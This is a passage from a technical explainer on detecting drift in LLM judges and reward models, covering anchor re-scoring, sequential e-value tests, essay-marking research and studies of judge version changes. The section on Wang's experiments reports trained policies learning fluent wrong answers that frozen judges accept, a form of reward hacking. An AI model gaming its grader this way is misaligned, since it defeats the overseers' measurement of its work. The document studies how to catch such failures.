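The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 30 tests, each uses a threshold of 0.05/30 = 0.0017, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The correction raises z₁ from 1.96 to 3.14, so detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about 143 independent anchors instead of 71. If the 120 responses are equivalent to 60 independent ones, the smallest shift the design can detect with 80% power is about 0.08.

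Holm's method loses less power than Bonferroni. The team sorts the 30 p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Holm's method has the same 5% guarantee but requires all the p-values, so it suits a review after the run. During the run, the team can use Bonferroni.

Testing each checkpoint only against the previous one is a poor way to reduce the number of alarms, because it can miss gradual drift. A grader that becomes 0.01 stricter at each of ten checkpoints would probably pass every test, despite a total shift of 0.10. Comparing each checkpoint with the first scoring would reveal the shift as it grows.

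### Li's test for continuous monitoring

The Bonferroni correction requires the team to know the number of tests in advance. Someone monitoring a deployed judge may want to test after every new score for as long as the product runs. Li designed the anchor monitor, described earlier, for this situation.

If y is the current judge's score for a randomly drawn anchor and h is the anchor's human label, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

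g = (y − h + 1) / 2

The rescaled gap between the judge's score and the human's is between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 when they agree. The baseline q is the starting judge's average rescaled gap over the whole anchor set. A baseline of 0.52 means the starting judge scored 0.04 higher than the human raters on average.

The test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. To detect a harsher judge, it starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each re-scoring by an "e-value":

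e = 1 + λ(q − g)

The size of the bet is λ. Wealth grows when the gap is below the baseline and shrinks when the gap is above it. A parallel series uses 1 + λ(g − q) to detect a more lenient judge. Each quality the judge scores has its own pair of series, so R qualities give 2R series. The test raises an alarm when the wealth in any series reaches 2R/α, where α is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm.

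The bet λ can depend only on earlier gaps, so nobody can choose it after seeing the result. It also has an upper limit that keeps wealth from becoming negative. For a baseline of 0.52, the limit is 1/0.48 ≈ 2.08 when betting on a harsher judge.

#### A worked case

Suppose the baseline is 0.52 and every new gap is 0.42. The judge now scores 0.16 below the human labels instead of 0.04 above them, so it has become 0.20 harsher. With a bet of 1, each re-scoring multiplies wealth by 1 + (0.52 − 0.42) = 1.10. For five qualities and α = 0.1, the alarm threshold is 2 × 5/0.1 = 100.

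| Anchors re-scored | Wealth |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 17.4 |
| 40 | 45.3 |
| 48 | 97.0 |
| 49 | 106.7 |

With a bet of 1, the alarm comes at the 49th anchor. A bet of 2 would have reached the threshold after 26. Real gaps vary, which slows the growth. If they alternated between 0.22 and 0.62, still averaging 0.42, a bet of 1 would need 57 anchors. Li's method sets each bet by dividing the average of the earlier differences from the baseline by the average of their squares, so the bet is larger when the differences are consistent.

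#### Why checking at any time is safe

If the judge hasn't changed, a randomly drawn anchor has an expected gap of q, whatever the earlier gaps were. The expected value of q − g is then zero, so the expected e-value is 1 for any λ chosen in advance, and expected wealth stays at 1.

Now suppose the bettor stops as soon as wealth reaches some level c. Stopping early can't turn fair bets into profitable ones, so expected wealth is still at most 1. Let p be the chance of ever reaching c. Wealth is never negative, so expected wealth is at least p × c. Therefore p is at most 1/c, which is Ville's inequality.

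With a threshold of 100, each series has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Five qualities make ten series, so the chance that any of them raises one is at most 10%, which is α. This limit holds however long monitoring lasts and however often checks are made. An ordinary 5% test has no such limit, because every check adds another chance of a false alarm.

#### Attributing an alarm to the judge or the system

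Li's full monitor also watches the scores of the product's new responses and raises a main alarm if they fall. To tell a worse product from a harsher judge, Li compares the timing of this alarm with that of the anchor alarm, using a guard window of W items:

- If neither alarm has occurred, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm occurs before the main alarm, or no more than W items after it, the verdict is "judge".
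- If the main alarm occurs and no anchor alarm follows within W items, the verdict is "system", meaning the product.

Suppose the main alarm occurs at item 600 and the anchor alarm at item 850. With a window of 300, the verdict is "judge"; with a window of 150, it is "system". A wider window allows more time to detect a change in the judge through the anchors, but it delays any "system" verdict. When both the judge and the system have changed, the verdict is still "judge", because Li considers the main alarm unreliable once the judge has changed.

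### What Li's simulations found

Li tested the method in simulated deployment monitoring, where no policy was learning from the scores. The streams came from two datasets of 1,498 items each, HelpSteer2 (assistant responses scored on five qualities) and TL;DR (summaries scored on four). Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change in the judge or product started at item 300. Li ran every condition with 60 random seeds and α = 0.1.

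One condition used the Gemini replacement described earlier, which made the judge slightly more lenient.

| Anchor set | Re-scoring schedule | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 anchors | One every 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 anchors | One every 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 anchors | One every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The smallest anchor set also had the slowest schedule, with 45 re-scorings after the change compared with 180 for the largest, so the improvement isn't due to the number of anchors alone. With the largest set, the median delay before an alarm was about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or roughly 100 and 111 re-scorings.

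Li also compared the test with two older methods on the same anchor scores. A rolling z-test compares the latest scores with the baseline at the 5% level after every re-scoring. Page–Hinkley tracks accumulated deviations from the baseline, and Li set its threshold using separate streams in which nothing changed. Each cell gives the HelpSteer2 result, then the TL;DR result.

| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | New judge detected |
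|---|---|---|
| Li's test | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |

The 97% is 58 of 60 streams. The earlier count was 60 of 60, and the difference is probably because this comparison excludes alarms raised before the change. The z-test raised such early alarms in 16 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 10 of 60 TL;DR streams.

With the new Gemini judge, the monitor never gave the verdict "system", which attributes the change to the product. This is a weak test of the guard window because the new judge was more lenient, which raises scores, and the main alarm responds only to falls. The stricter scoring prompt is a better test because it lowered most scores. Li ran 120 streams per dataset with this prompt, half of them with a worse product as well. With a window of 50 items, the monitor wrongly gave the verdict "system" in 29 HelpSteer2 streams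 and 5 TL;DR streams. With a window of 300, the numbers fell to 10 and 0.

With too few re-scorings, a monitor can attribute a change in the judge to the product. When Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used 50 anchors on the slowest schedule, the monitor made this error in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams where only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors on the fastest schedule, it never made this error.

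### Using the test in a training run

A run with ten checkpoints rarely needs a test that allows unlimited checks. In the earlier design, each checkpoint provides 120 re-scorings at once, more than Li's monitor typically needed to detect the new judge. A paired test with a Bonferroni correction is simpler. It is also likely to be more sensitive, because subtracting each anchor's first score removes the judge's lasting disagreements with the human raters on particular items, whereas Li's gaps include those disagreements.

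A team that uses Li's test should apply it to individual anchors. With one average gap per checkpoint, wealth in the worked case would be only 2.6 after all ten checkpoints. The team should also draw the anchors at random with replacement, as Li did, because the proof requires every draw to have the same expected gap regardless of earlier draws.

The method is more useful when a provider could change a hosted judge partway through a run. The training software could re-score one anchor after every step, and in the worked example it would raise an alarm 49 steps after the change.

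Li's simulations replayed stored scores, so each judge always gave the same anchor the same score, and the baseline was exact. With a live judge that samples its output, the baseline is an estimate. Any error in it makes the bets slightly unfair, and a long enough run could eventually raise an alarm for a judge that hasn't changed. Scoring the anchors several times at the start keeps this error small. If single scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.07, five scorings of 200 anchors give a baseline average with a standard error of about 0.002.

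The guard window works less well for a co-adapted grader. Li's rule is useful when the judge rarely changes, but a co-adapted grader changes throughout the run, so the rule would nearly always return "judge", whatever had happened to the policy. A team that has saved the old grader can instead calculate the response and grader terms directly.

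## What re-scoring has found in essay marking and agent review

Examination boards had to deal with changing standards long before automated graders were used to train models. If a board sets the same essay question in two different years and the average mark rises, the students may have written better or the markers may have become more lenient. To find out which, the board has its current markers re-score some of the earlier papers, a method testing specialists call trend scoring.

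The earlier papers serve the same purpose as anchor items. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) notes that its results on trend scoring also apply when one scoring engine re-scores another's papers. The evidence below comes from essay marking and reviews of a deployed product, and none of it comes from a training run.

### Drift among human markers

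In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP English Literature and Composition Examination*, Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) used fixed essays during a live marking session for an American high-school exam. Each student's essay received only one rating, so there were no shared essays on which to compare markers. A panel of experienced markers therefore chose benchmark essays in advance and agreed on a rating for each, and all the markers received copies during the session. The researchers looked for changes in the markers' severity, accuracy and use of the rating scale.

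*Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) found that some markers' accuracy changed during marking of the 2002 exam, while others changed how they used the scale. Either change can occur without affecting the average score a marker gives.

Changes in markers' standards can have little effect on students' scores. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research in which essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points, possibly in part because the opposing shifts cancelled out. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company and so has an interest in this result, although the study appeared in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*.

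### How the choice of papers affects the result

A trend-scoring study can show drift even when the markers' standards haven't changed. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives an example of a pass-or-fail question on which 80% of papers originally passed. Because markers are not perfectly consistent, a second marker with the same standard passes 90% of the papers that passed the first time and 40% of those that failed.

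The first three rows of the table come from their example, and the last applies the same percentages to an even split of passes and fails. The markers' standard is the same in every row.

| Papers in the sample that first passed | Papers that pass on re-scoring | Same verdict both times | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 87% | 0.41 |
| 80% (the original proportion) | 80% | 84% | 0.50 |
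| 70% | 75% | 81% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 65% | 75% | 0.50 |

With an even split, regression to the mean makes the markers look 15 percentage points more lenient. Some of the papers that failed were unlucky with their first marker, and many of those pass the second time. A sample with too many fails contains too many of these papers. The measures of agreement are no more reliable. In the first three rows, the share of identical verdicts falls while kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rises.

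Selection can also hide a real change. Suppose the markers become stricter and pass only 75% of the earlier passes and 25% of the earlier fails. In a sample split evenly between earlier passes and earlier fails, the pass rate is 50% both times. In the original mix, it would fall from 80% to 65%. McClellan and colleagues warn that some samples have almost no power to detect a real difference.

Boards still have good reasons to over-sample some scores. If very few papers earned the top mark, a proportional sample might contain none of them, and the board couldn't check how markers now score them. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American pupils, therefore mixes equal and proportional sampling.

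Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, tested possible analyses in a large simulation. An ordinary paired t-test produced far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of papers at each score, and worked properly only when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original papers. Their alternative compares papers within each original score level. For papers that first scored 3, for example, it compares this year's scores with the second scores that other markers gave in the original year. Its average false-alarm rates were about 1 to 2%, regardless of how the papers were sampled. Donoghue and colleagues also considered reweighting the sample to match the original mix, which corrects the expected result but not necessarily the significance test.

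A team building an anchor set for an LLM judge can make the same mistake. Suppose it scores 500 responses once, keeps the 50 lowest and 50 highest, and uses those scores as the baseline. Some of the low scores were low by chance and will rise on re-scoring, even if the judge hasn't changed. The high ones will tend to fall, so the judge will seem to have narrowed its range. With an automated grader, the team can easily fix this by scoring the chosen anchors again and using only the new scores as the baseline. Choosing anchors by their human labels also avoids the problem. The problem doesn't arise for a reward model that always gives the same response the same score.

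### Twelve LLM judges marking the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, applies methods from examination research to LLM judges. Twelve judges from four providers scored essays from a collection of 2,377, three times each. The collection contained 1,400 English essays and 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Only 11 judges scored the English essays because a provider withdrew one of the models partway through. The study used about 110,000 calls and cost about $460.

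Sunkavalli pre-registered the main analyses, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before data collection. This makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards, but the date is recorded in a repository that the author controls, and no outside party has confirmed it.

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human marks on average, and the strictest scored 189 points below them. Yet every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation does not measure severity. On the English essays, two trained human markers differed by no more than 1% of the score range on average, while the judges' averages spread over 15 to 33% of it. A range across 11 judges will be wider than a gap between two people, but even by standard deviation, which is a fairer comparison, the judges varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans.

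#### Five version changes

The study compared an older and a newer model in five cases, using the Portuguese essays. The shifts were calculated from unrounded figures, so some differ by a point from the gaps beside them.

| Change of judge | Old judge's average gap from human marks | New judge's average gap | Shift in severity | Change in agreement with humans (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
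| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | 45 more lenient | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | 133 stricter | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | 19 stricter | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | 125 more lenient | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 | −40 | 71 stricter | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts were statistically significant at the 1% level after correcting for five comparisons. Their direction was unpredictable even within one model family, since Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next.

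Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity shifts while agreement with humans stays practically the same. The measure of agreement was quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The prediction failed, as agreement clearly changed in four cases and the Llama result was inconclusive.

The average gaps may explain this, because agreement rose when the new judge's average was closer to the human marks and fell when it was further away. Llama went from 30 points too lenient to 40 points too strict, which left it about as far from the human marks as before, so agreement would not be expected to change much. A team that monitored only agreement could therefore have missed this 71-point shift. Correlation would have been even less useful, since Sonnet's correlation with the human marks was 0.51 before the 133-point fall and 0.53 after it.

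All the judges ran on one hosting platform, and its software may have changed along with the models. The judges also had to answer in at most 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before scoring. The results are most relevant to a run in which a provider replaces a hosted judge. They don't show how much a reward model changes between rounds of retraining, or how much a judge changes when it trains with the policy.

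#### How many essays the check needed

For each change of judge, Sunkavalli tested how often a small set of re-scored essays would reveal the shift. Both versions of the judge scored the same essays three times, and a paired t-test compared the averages. With 20 essays, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five shifts. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift took about 100 essays. When the judge hadn't changed, the test raised a false alarm 4 to 6% of the time.

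Monitoring agreement with human marks was less efficient. It detected the 133-point Sonnet shift 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% of the time with 50. It also requires human labels and doesn't show the size or direction of the shift. These rates come from resampling data Sunkavalli had already collected, and the analysis was not pre-registered.

To check for unannounced changes, the study also had every judge score 12 fixed essays at temperature zero near the start, middle and end of data collection. This revealed that the provider had withdrawn Sonnet 4, but only because every request to it failed, which any user would have noticed. No judge's scores shifted while its name stayed the same, so it is unclear how well 12 essays would detect such a change.

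### Converting one version's scores to another's scale

After detecting a shift, a team may want to compare scores from before and after it. Linking converts one grader version's scores to another's scale by means of items that both have scored. Let m₀ and d₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the old version's anchor scores, and mₜ and dₜ those of the new version. The simplest conversion of a new score s adds a constant:

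L(s) = s + (m₀ − mₜ)

Linear linking also adjusts the spread:

L(s) = m₀ + (d₀ / dₜ)(s − mₜ)

Suppose the old version's anchor scores have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the new version's have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

| New score | Converted by adding a constant | Converted by linear linking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
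| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The two methods give the same result at the mean and differ more for scores further from it. Linear linking is better if the new grader really has compressed its scores, but it needs a good estimate of the spread, which the narrow Gemma scores described earlier could not provide. Both methods leave the order of responses unchanged, so neither can undo a change in how the grader ranks them. GRPO already cancels a constant shift or a change of scale within each prompt, so for a policy trained with it, linking mainly makes the reward log easier to interpret.

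#### What linking corrected in the essay study

Sunkavalli linked each judge to the human marks rather than to another judge. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 while its students' writing stayed the same, the average mark would fall by 133 points without a correction. Calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average. But a school would calibrate only once, and the error from a single calibration had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so about 95% of schools would end up within 13 points of the correct average.

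Calibration improved the scores of individual essays much less. Averaged over the judges, the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, was 191 points before calibration. Adding a constant estimated from 10 essays reduced it to 167, and estimating the constant from 100 essays reduced it only to 160. Linear linking reduced it to 154, but the difference from 160 is too small to show which method was better.

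Adjusting a judge's scores by a constant can remove only its average error. Sonnet 4.6 had a root-mean-square error of 243 points and an average gap of 189 from the human marks, so removing the gap leaves √(243² − 189²) ≈ 153 points. Llama 3.3 had an average gap of only 30 points but a root-mean-square error of 183, which leaves 181. Llama 3.3 was therefore less accurate on individual essays after both averages were corrected, even though its original average was closer to the human marks. Some of the remaining error is in the human marks, which came from websites that correct practice essays.

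This matters when a score decides whether an essay passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had a passing human mark but failed under Nova Lite. Calibration with 100 essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% now passed under Nova Lite despite a failing human mark, so more than a quarter of the results still differed from the human ones.

A constant also works poorly if severity depends on quality. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Regression to the mean exaggerates this pattern, because grouping essays by their human marks puts some that were marked too low in the weakest group and some that were marked too high in the strongest. To avoid this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one human marker's scores and compared the judges with a second marker. The judges still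 compressed the scale in two of the four essay sets, but not in the third, and the pattern was reversed in the fourth. Because the results vary, a team has to check for this pattern on its own anchors.

The constant may not apply to another rubric either. When the judges gave the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by different amounts, from 0.79 standard deviations in one direction to 0.41 in the other.

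#### How error builds up over several links

A long run may use many versions of a grader. If the team links each version to the one before, the errors in those links can accumulate. With k links whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the total error has a standard deviation of

σ√k

The table takes 6.6 points, the error from the essay study, as the error of every link.

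| Number of links | Standard deviation of the total error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 points | ±13 |
| 4 | 13.2 points | ±26 |
| 9 | 19.8 points | ±39 |
| 16 | 26.4 points | ±52 |

After nine links, the typical error is as large as the real shift between the two Opus versions. Errors in the same direction add up faster. If each link's estimate of the change is 5 points too low, the total after nine links is 45 points too low.

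This accumulation is avoidable. If the team adds a constant at each link and always uses the same recorded scores on the same anchors, the intermediate versions cancel out:

(m₀ − m₁) + (m₁ − m₂) = m₀ − m₂

The chain then gives the same answer as linking the first version directly to the last. Errors build up when each link uses different anchors, for instance because the team replaced a set that had leaked into training. Keeping some of the original anchors in every set lets the team link each version directly to the first. Calibrating each version against human labels, as Sunkavalli did, also avoids the need for a chain.

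### Human reviewers of an AI interviewer

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper from October, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches and scored them on nine aspects, such as delays and freezes. Every batch contained new interviews, with no fixed examples to re-score, so a change in scores could come from the agent, the candidates or the reviewers.

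Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and took about half of each later batch, and a third reviewer scored part of one batch. Zhang and Esposito model each score as

score = θₜ + γᵣ + noise

where θₜ is the agent's reliability in batch t and γᵣ is the severity of reviewer r. Within one batch the agent is the same for everyone, so the difference between A's and B's average scores estimates the difference in their severity. This requires that neither reviewer received harder interviews than the other. The overlap links the two reviewers' scales, much as shared anchors would.

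Reviewer B's scores on the combined index were 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A's. B scored 112 of the 260 recordings (43%) in the batch of 10 August, which lowered the batch average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. The raw average was only 0.13 higher than in the batch of 9 May, which A scored alone, but the rise was 0.48 after adjusting for the reviewers. Over the whole period, the raw trend was almost flat, at 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the adjusted trend was 0.102. After smoothing out some of the noise between batches, Zhang and Esposito estimate a total improvement of 0.53 standard deviations.

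B was stricter than A on some aspects but not all. The gap was 1.40 standard deviations for delays but only 0.13 for the structure of the conversation, and B flagged critical failures less often. The reviewers differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and mostly agreed on whether a particular event, such as a freeze, had occurred. A single correction for severity would therefore have distorted the results for particular aspects.

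The model assumes that the gap between A and B is constant over time. In the nine batches they shared, the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, and a statistical test rejected an exactly constant gap. The variation seems too small to explain the overall improvement. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment for B, rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month.

A more serious problem is that both reviewers could have become more lenient together. The gap between them would have stayed the same while A's scores and the adjusted index rose, as they would if the agent had improved. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two explanations, and they assume that the reviewers interpreted the rubric the same way throughout. The same risk applies to a training run that uses two LLM judges to check each other, particularly if one provider updates both.

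Support tickets provide some outside evidence. From May to September, tickets about interviews grew more slowly than tickets about technical issues, so the ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets fell by about 10% a month. This is consistent with a better agent, but the mix of candidates was also changing, which could have affected how readily people complained.

The firm had the recordings, so it could have tested the assumption directly with fixed anchors. A and B could have re-scored a few dozen of the March interviews in August, mixed in with new ones so that they wouldn't stand out. Higher scores the second time would have suggested that at least part of the 0.53 came from the reviewers becoming more lenient.

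## Why stable anchor scores can accompany failure on new responses

Re-scoring the March interviews would have tested whether the recruitment firm's reviewers had become more lenient by August, but not whether they scored the August interviews correctly. Anchors have the same limit in training. The clearest case is a frozen grader that always gives the same text the same score. It passes the anchor test because nothing that affects its scores has changed, even if the policy has moved to responses that the grader overrates. That error is in the response term of the reward equation, which anchor scores don't measure.

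*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) describes the classic case, over-optimisation, in which the policy improves at first and then gets worse. A team that re-scored anchors with an unchanged reward model would get the same scores before and after the policy started getting worse.

### A frozen judge that accepted more and more wrong answers

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems, with frozen LLM judges (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) as the graders. Each judge was given the problem and the trained model's solution, but not the correct answer, and was prompted to assess whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probability the judge assigned to "Yes" than to "No". The judge generated no text, so its score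 for a given solution could vary only through rounding.

Wang periodically had the policy answer 200 test problems from outside the training set, using greedy decoding. Wang then measured the policy's accuracy against an answer key and the share of its answers that the training judge accepted. The table compares both measures at the start of training and at step 150, averaged over two to four runs.

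| Judge | Policy parameters | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

In the second row, the judge accepted about 114 of the 200 answers at the start and 182 at the end, while the number of correct answers fell from about 66 to 50. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, it must have accepted at least 48 wrong ones at the start and 132 at the end.

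Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge. Average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any of them, which is about one standard error, so small gains are possible. Unlike in the pattern that Gao and colleagues described, accuracy did not clearly improve before it declined.

Wang's results don't show that the judge caused the smaller policy's lack of improvement. With the answer key as the reward instead, that policy gained only 2.2 percentage points on 500 test problems, which could be chance, while the larger policy gained 5.4. The weakest judge does appear to have caused the steep fall in accuracy, though, because accuracy with the answer key as the reward was still 32% at step 150.

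Wang also tracked the wrong answers among the smaller policy's training samples. The Qwen2.5-3B judge accepted about 27% of them before training and 86% of those sampled in steps 101 to 150. If a team had saved 100 of the early wrong answers as anchors, the judge would accept about 27 of them at the start and the same 27 at step 150.

The new wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. One problem asks how many pictures three children drew altogether. The solution correctly finds that they drew 5, 8 and 28, then gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted it with a score of 0.82. An anchor set whose wrong answers were all obviously wrong would not have revealed this weakness.

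These results come from small models on one kind of problem. The judges did not reason before answering, and training included no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. An AI model carried out all the computations under Wang's direction, so an independent replication would be valuable.

#### What a test before training could predict

Wang used labelled examples to calculate each judge's AUC, which is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC before training tended to accept fewer wrong answers by the end, although the correlation of −0.69 has a wide interval (−0.94 to −0.14). A team can use this kind of test to choose between judges, but judges with similar results may still behave differently later.

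| Judge for the 0.5-billion policy | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |

The last three judges were hard to tell apart at the start. By the end, OLMo-2 accepted 13 percentage points more of its policy's wrong answers than Llama did.

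### How two graders can agree on anchors and differ elsewhere

Suppose one grader passes an answer about painkillers only if it states the correct maximum daily dose, while another passes any answer that states a daily dose, correct or not. If every good anchor states the correct dose and every bad one states no dose, the two graders give the same verdict on every anchor. They disagree once the policy starts to state wrong doses, which none of the anchors contain.

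Reward models can differ in this way even when they learn from the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models retrained from different random seeds. The reward models stayed fixed while the policy trained, but their rankings of its summaries diverged. A comparison on the starting policy's summaries would have overestimated how well the reward models agreed later.

A grader can also lose accuracy when it scores responses from a better model than the ones that produced its training examples. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on pairs of solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model. The solutions came from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. The researchers combined three base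 models with three training methods to make nine kinds of judge, and trained each kind once on the older models' solutions and once on the newer models'. No policy was trained on the judges' verdicts.

| What changes | What stays the same | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | Range over nine kinds of judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on newer instead of older solutions | Judge trained on older solutions | −3.6 | −6.2 to −0.9 |
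| Train on newer instead of older solutions | Test on newer solutions | +4.1 | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Train on newer instead of older solutions | Test on older solutions | −1.1 | −3.3 to +2.1 |

The drop in the first row is better explained by the newer models' responses being unfamiliar to the judges than by their mistakes being harder to spot. When Singh and colleagues trained judges on the newer solutions, eight of the nine judged those more accurately than the older ones.

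The last two rows also matter for a co-adapted grader. Suppose a team retrains its judge on the policy's latest responses halfway through a run, but all its anchors date from the start. If the judge's accuracy changed by the averages in the table, it would rise 4.1 points on current responses but fall 1.1 points on the anchors, so old anchors can miss an improvement in the grader as well as a failure.

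Testing a judge on familiar prompts can also overstate its accuracy. Singh and colleagues tested each judge on new solutions to problems from its training data and solutions to problems it had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 cases, by as much as 10.2 points. This is another reason to keep the anchors' prompts out of the grader's training data.

### Criteria that every response satisfies

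A criterion can stop being useful for training even if its meaning stays the same. *RARE* describes training runs in which a policy learned to write video scripts and an LLM judge scored them against a rubric. In one example, all eight scripts in a group received full marks on a criterion that checked whether the script included everything the user had asked for. Early scripts with missing elements would still fail that criterion, so the anchor scores would look normal. But the criterion no longer gave the policy a training signal to favor one of its current scripts over another.

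RARE replaces such criteria during training. Here, the new criterion asked whether the story explained its events. One of the eight scripts received full marks because its ending accounted for the earlier clues. Another received zero because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained. Across 3,336 rounds of replacement, in 78.2% of cases the new criteria gave different scores to scripts that had all tied under the old ones.

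A criterion can still be useful after every script in one group receives full marks. For 940 of these rounds, the researchers later generated eight new scripts for the same request and scored them under the criteria they had replaced. All eight scripts received full marks in 56.0% of cases at the end of the first pass through the training data, and in 66.3% at the end of training. In the remaining cases, at least one script lost marks under the old criteria, so a team should look at several groups before removing a criterion.

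Small groups make this mistake more likely. When the researchers looked at only four of the eight scores under the new criteria, 13.2% of groups seemed to have full marks throughout, even though at least one of the other four scripts had scored lower. With six scores, the figure was 4.7%.

### Labelling the policy's current responses

The most direct way to check a grader on new responses is to sample the policy's current responses, label them independently, and compare the labels with the grader's scores. The labels can come from people or, for some tasks, from an answer key. If each score estimates the probability that an answer is correct, the average score should match the share of correct answers. If the average score exceeds that share by a growing amount, this suggests that the policy is finding answers the grader overrates.

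*Calibrated Decision Rewards* measured this gap throughout a run. Before training, it adjusted its 26-billion-parameter judge's probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four models other than the policy, and then froze the judge. For all 100 steps, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, measured at each step with 256 of the answer-key labels described earlier. A more conventional judge built on the same model stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below true accuracy in its own run.

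A second experiment used the frozen judge on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly got wrong.

| Training problems | Average score minus true accuracy | What re-scored anchors would show |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | −0.04 to −0.06 | No change |
| Hard problems only | +0.11 | No change |

On the hard problems, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed between 9% and 10% throughout training, so the overestimate seems to come from the change in problems rather than from the policy learning to exploit the judge. Anchors drawn from the full set would not have revealed the overestimate.

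Among the studies discussed here, these are the most detailed measurements of a frozen grader on a changing policy, and they are encouraging. But they come from single runs on mathematics, and the company that built the judge also ran the study.

It is also unclear why this judge remained so much more reliable than those in Wang's study. The initial adjustment can't fully explain the difference, because Wang also adjusted the judges' scores to match labelled answers before training. The relative size of judge and policy can't fully explain it either. This judge was about 15 times as large as its policy, a ratio similar to that of Wang's Qwen2.5-7B judge and 0.5-billion-parameter policy, yet the share of wrong answers Wang's judge accepted rose from 16% to 47%. The studies did differ in the judge's absolute size, its training and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

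#### What the average gap leaves out

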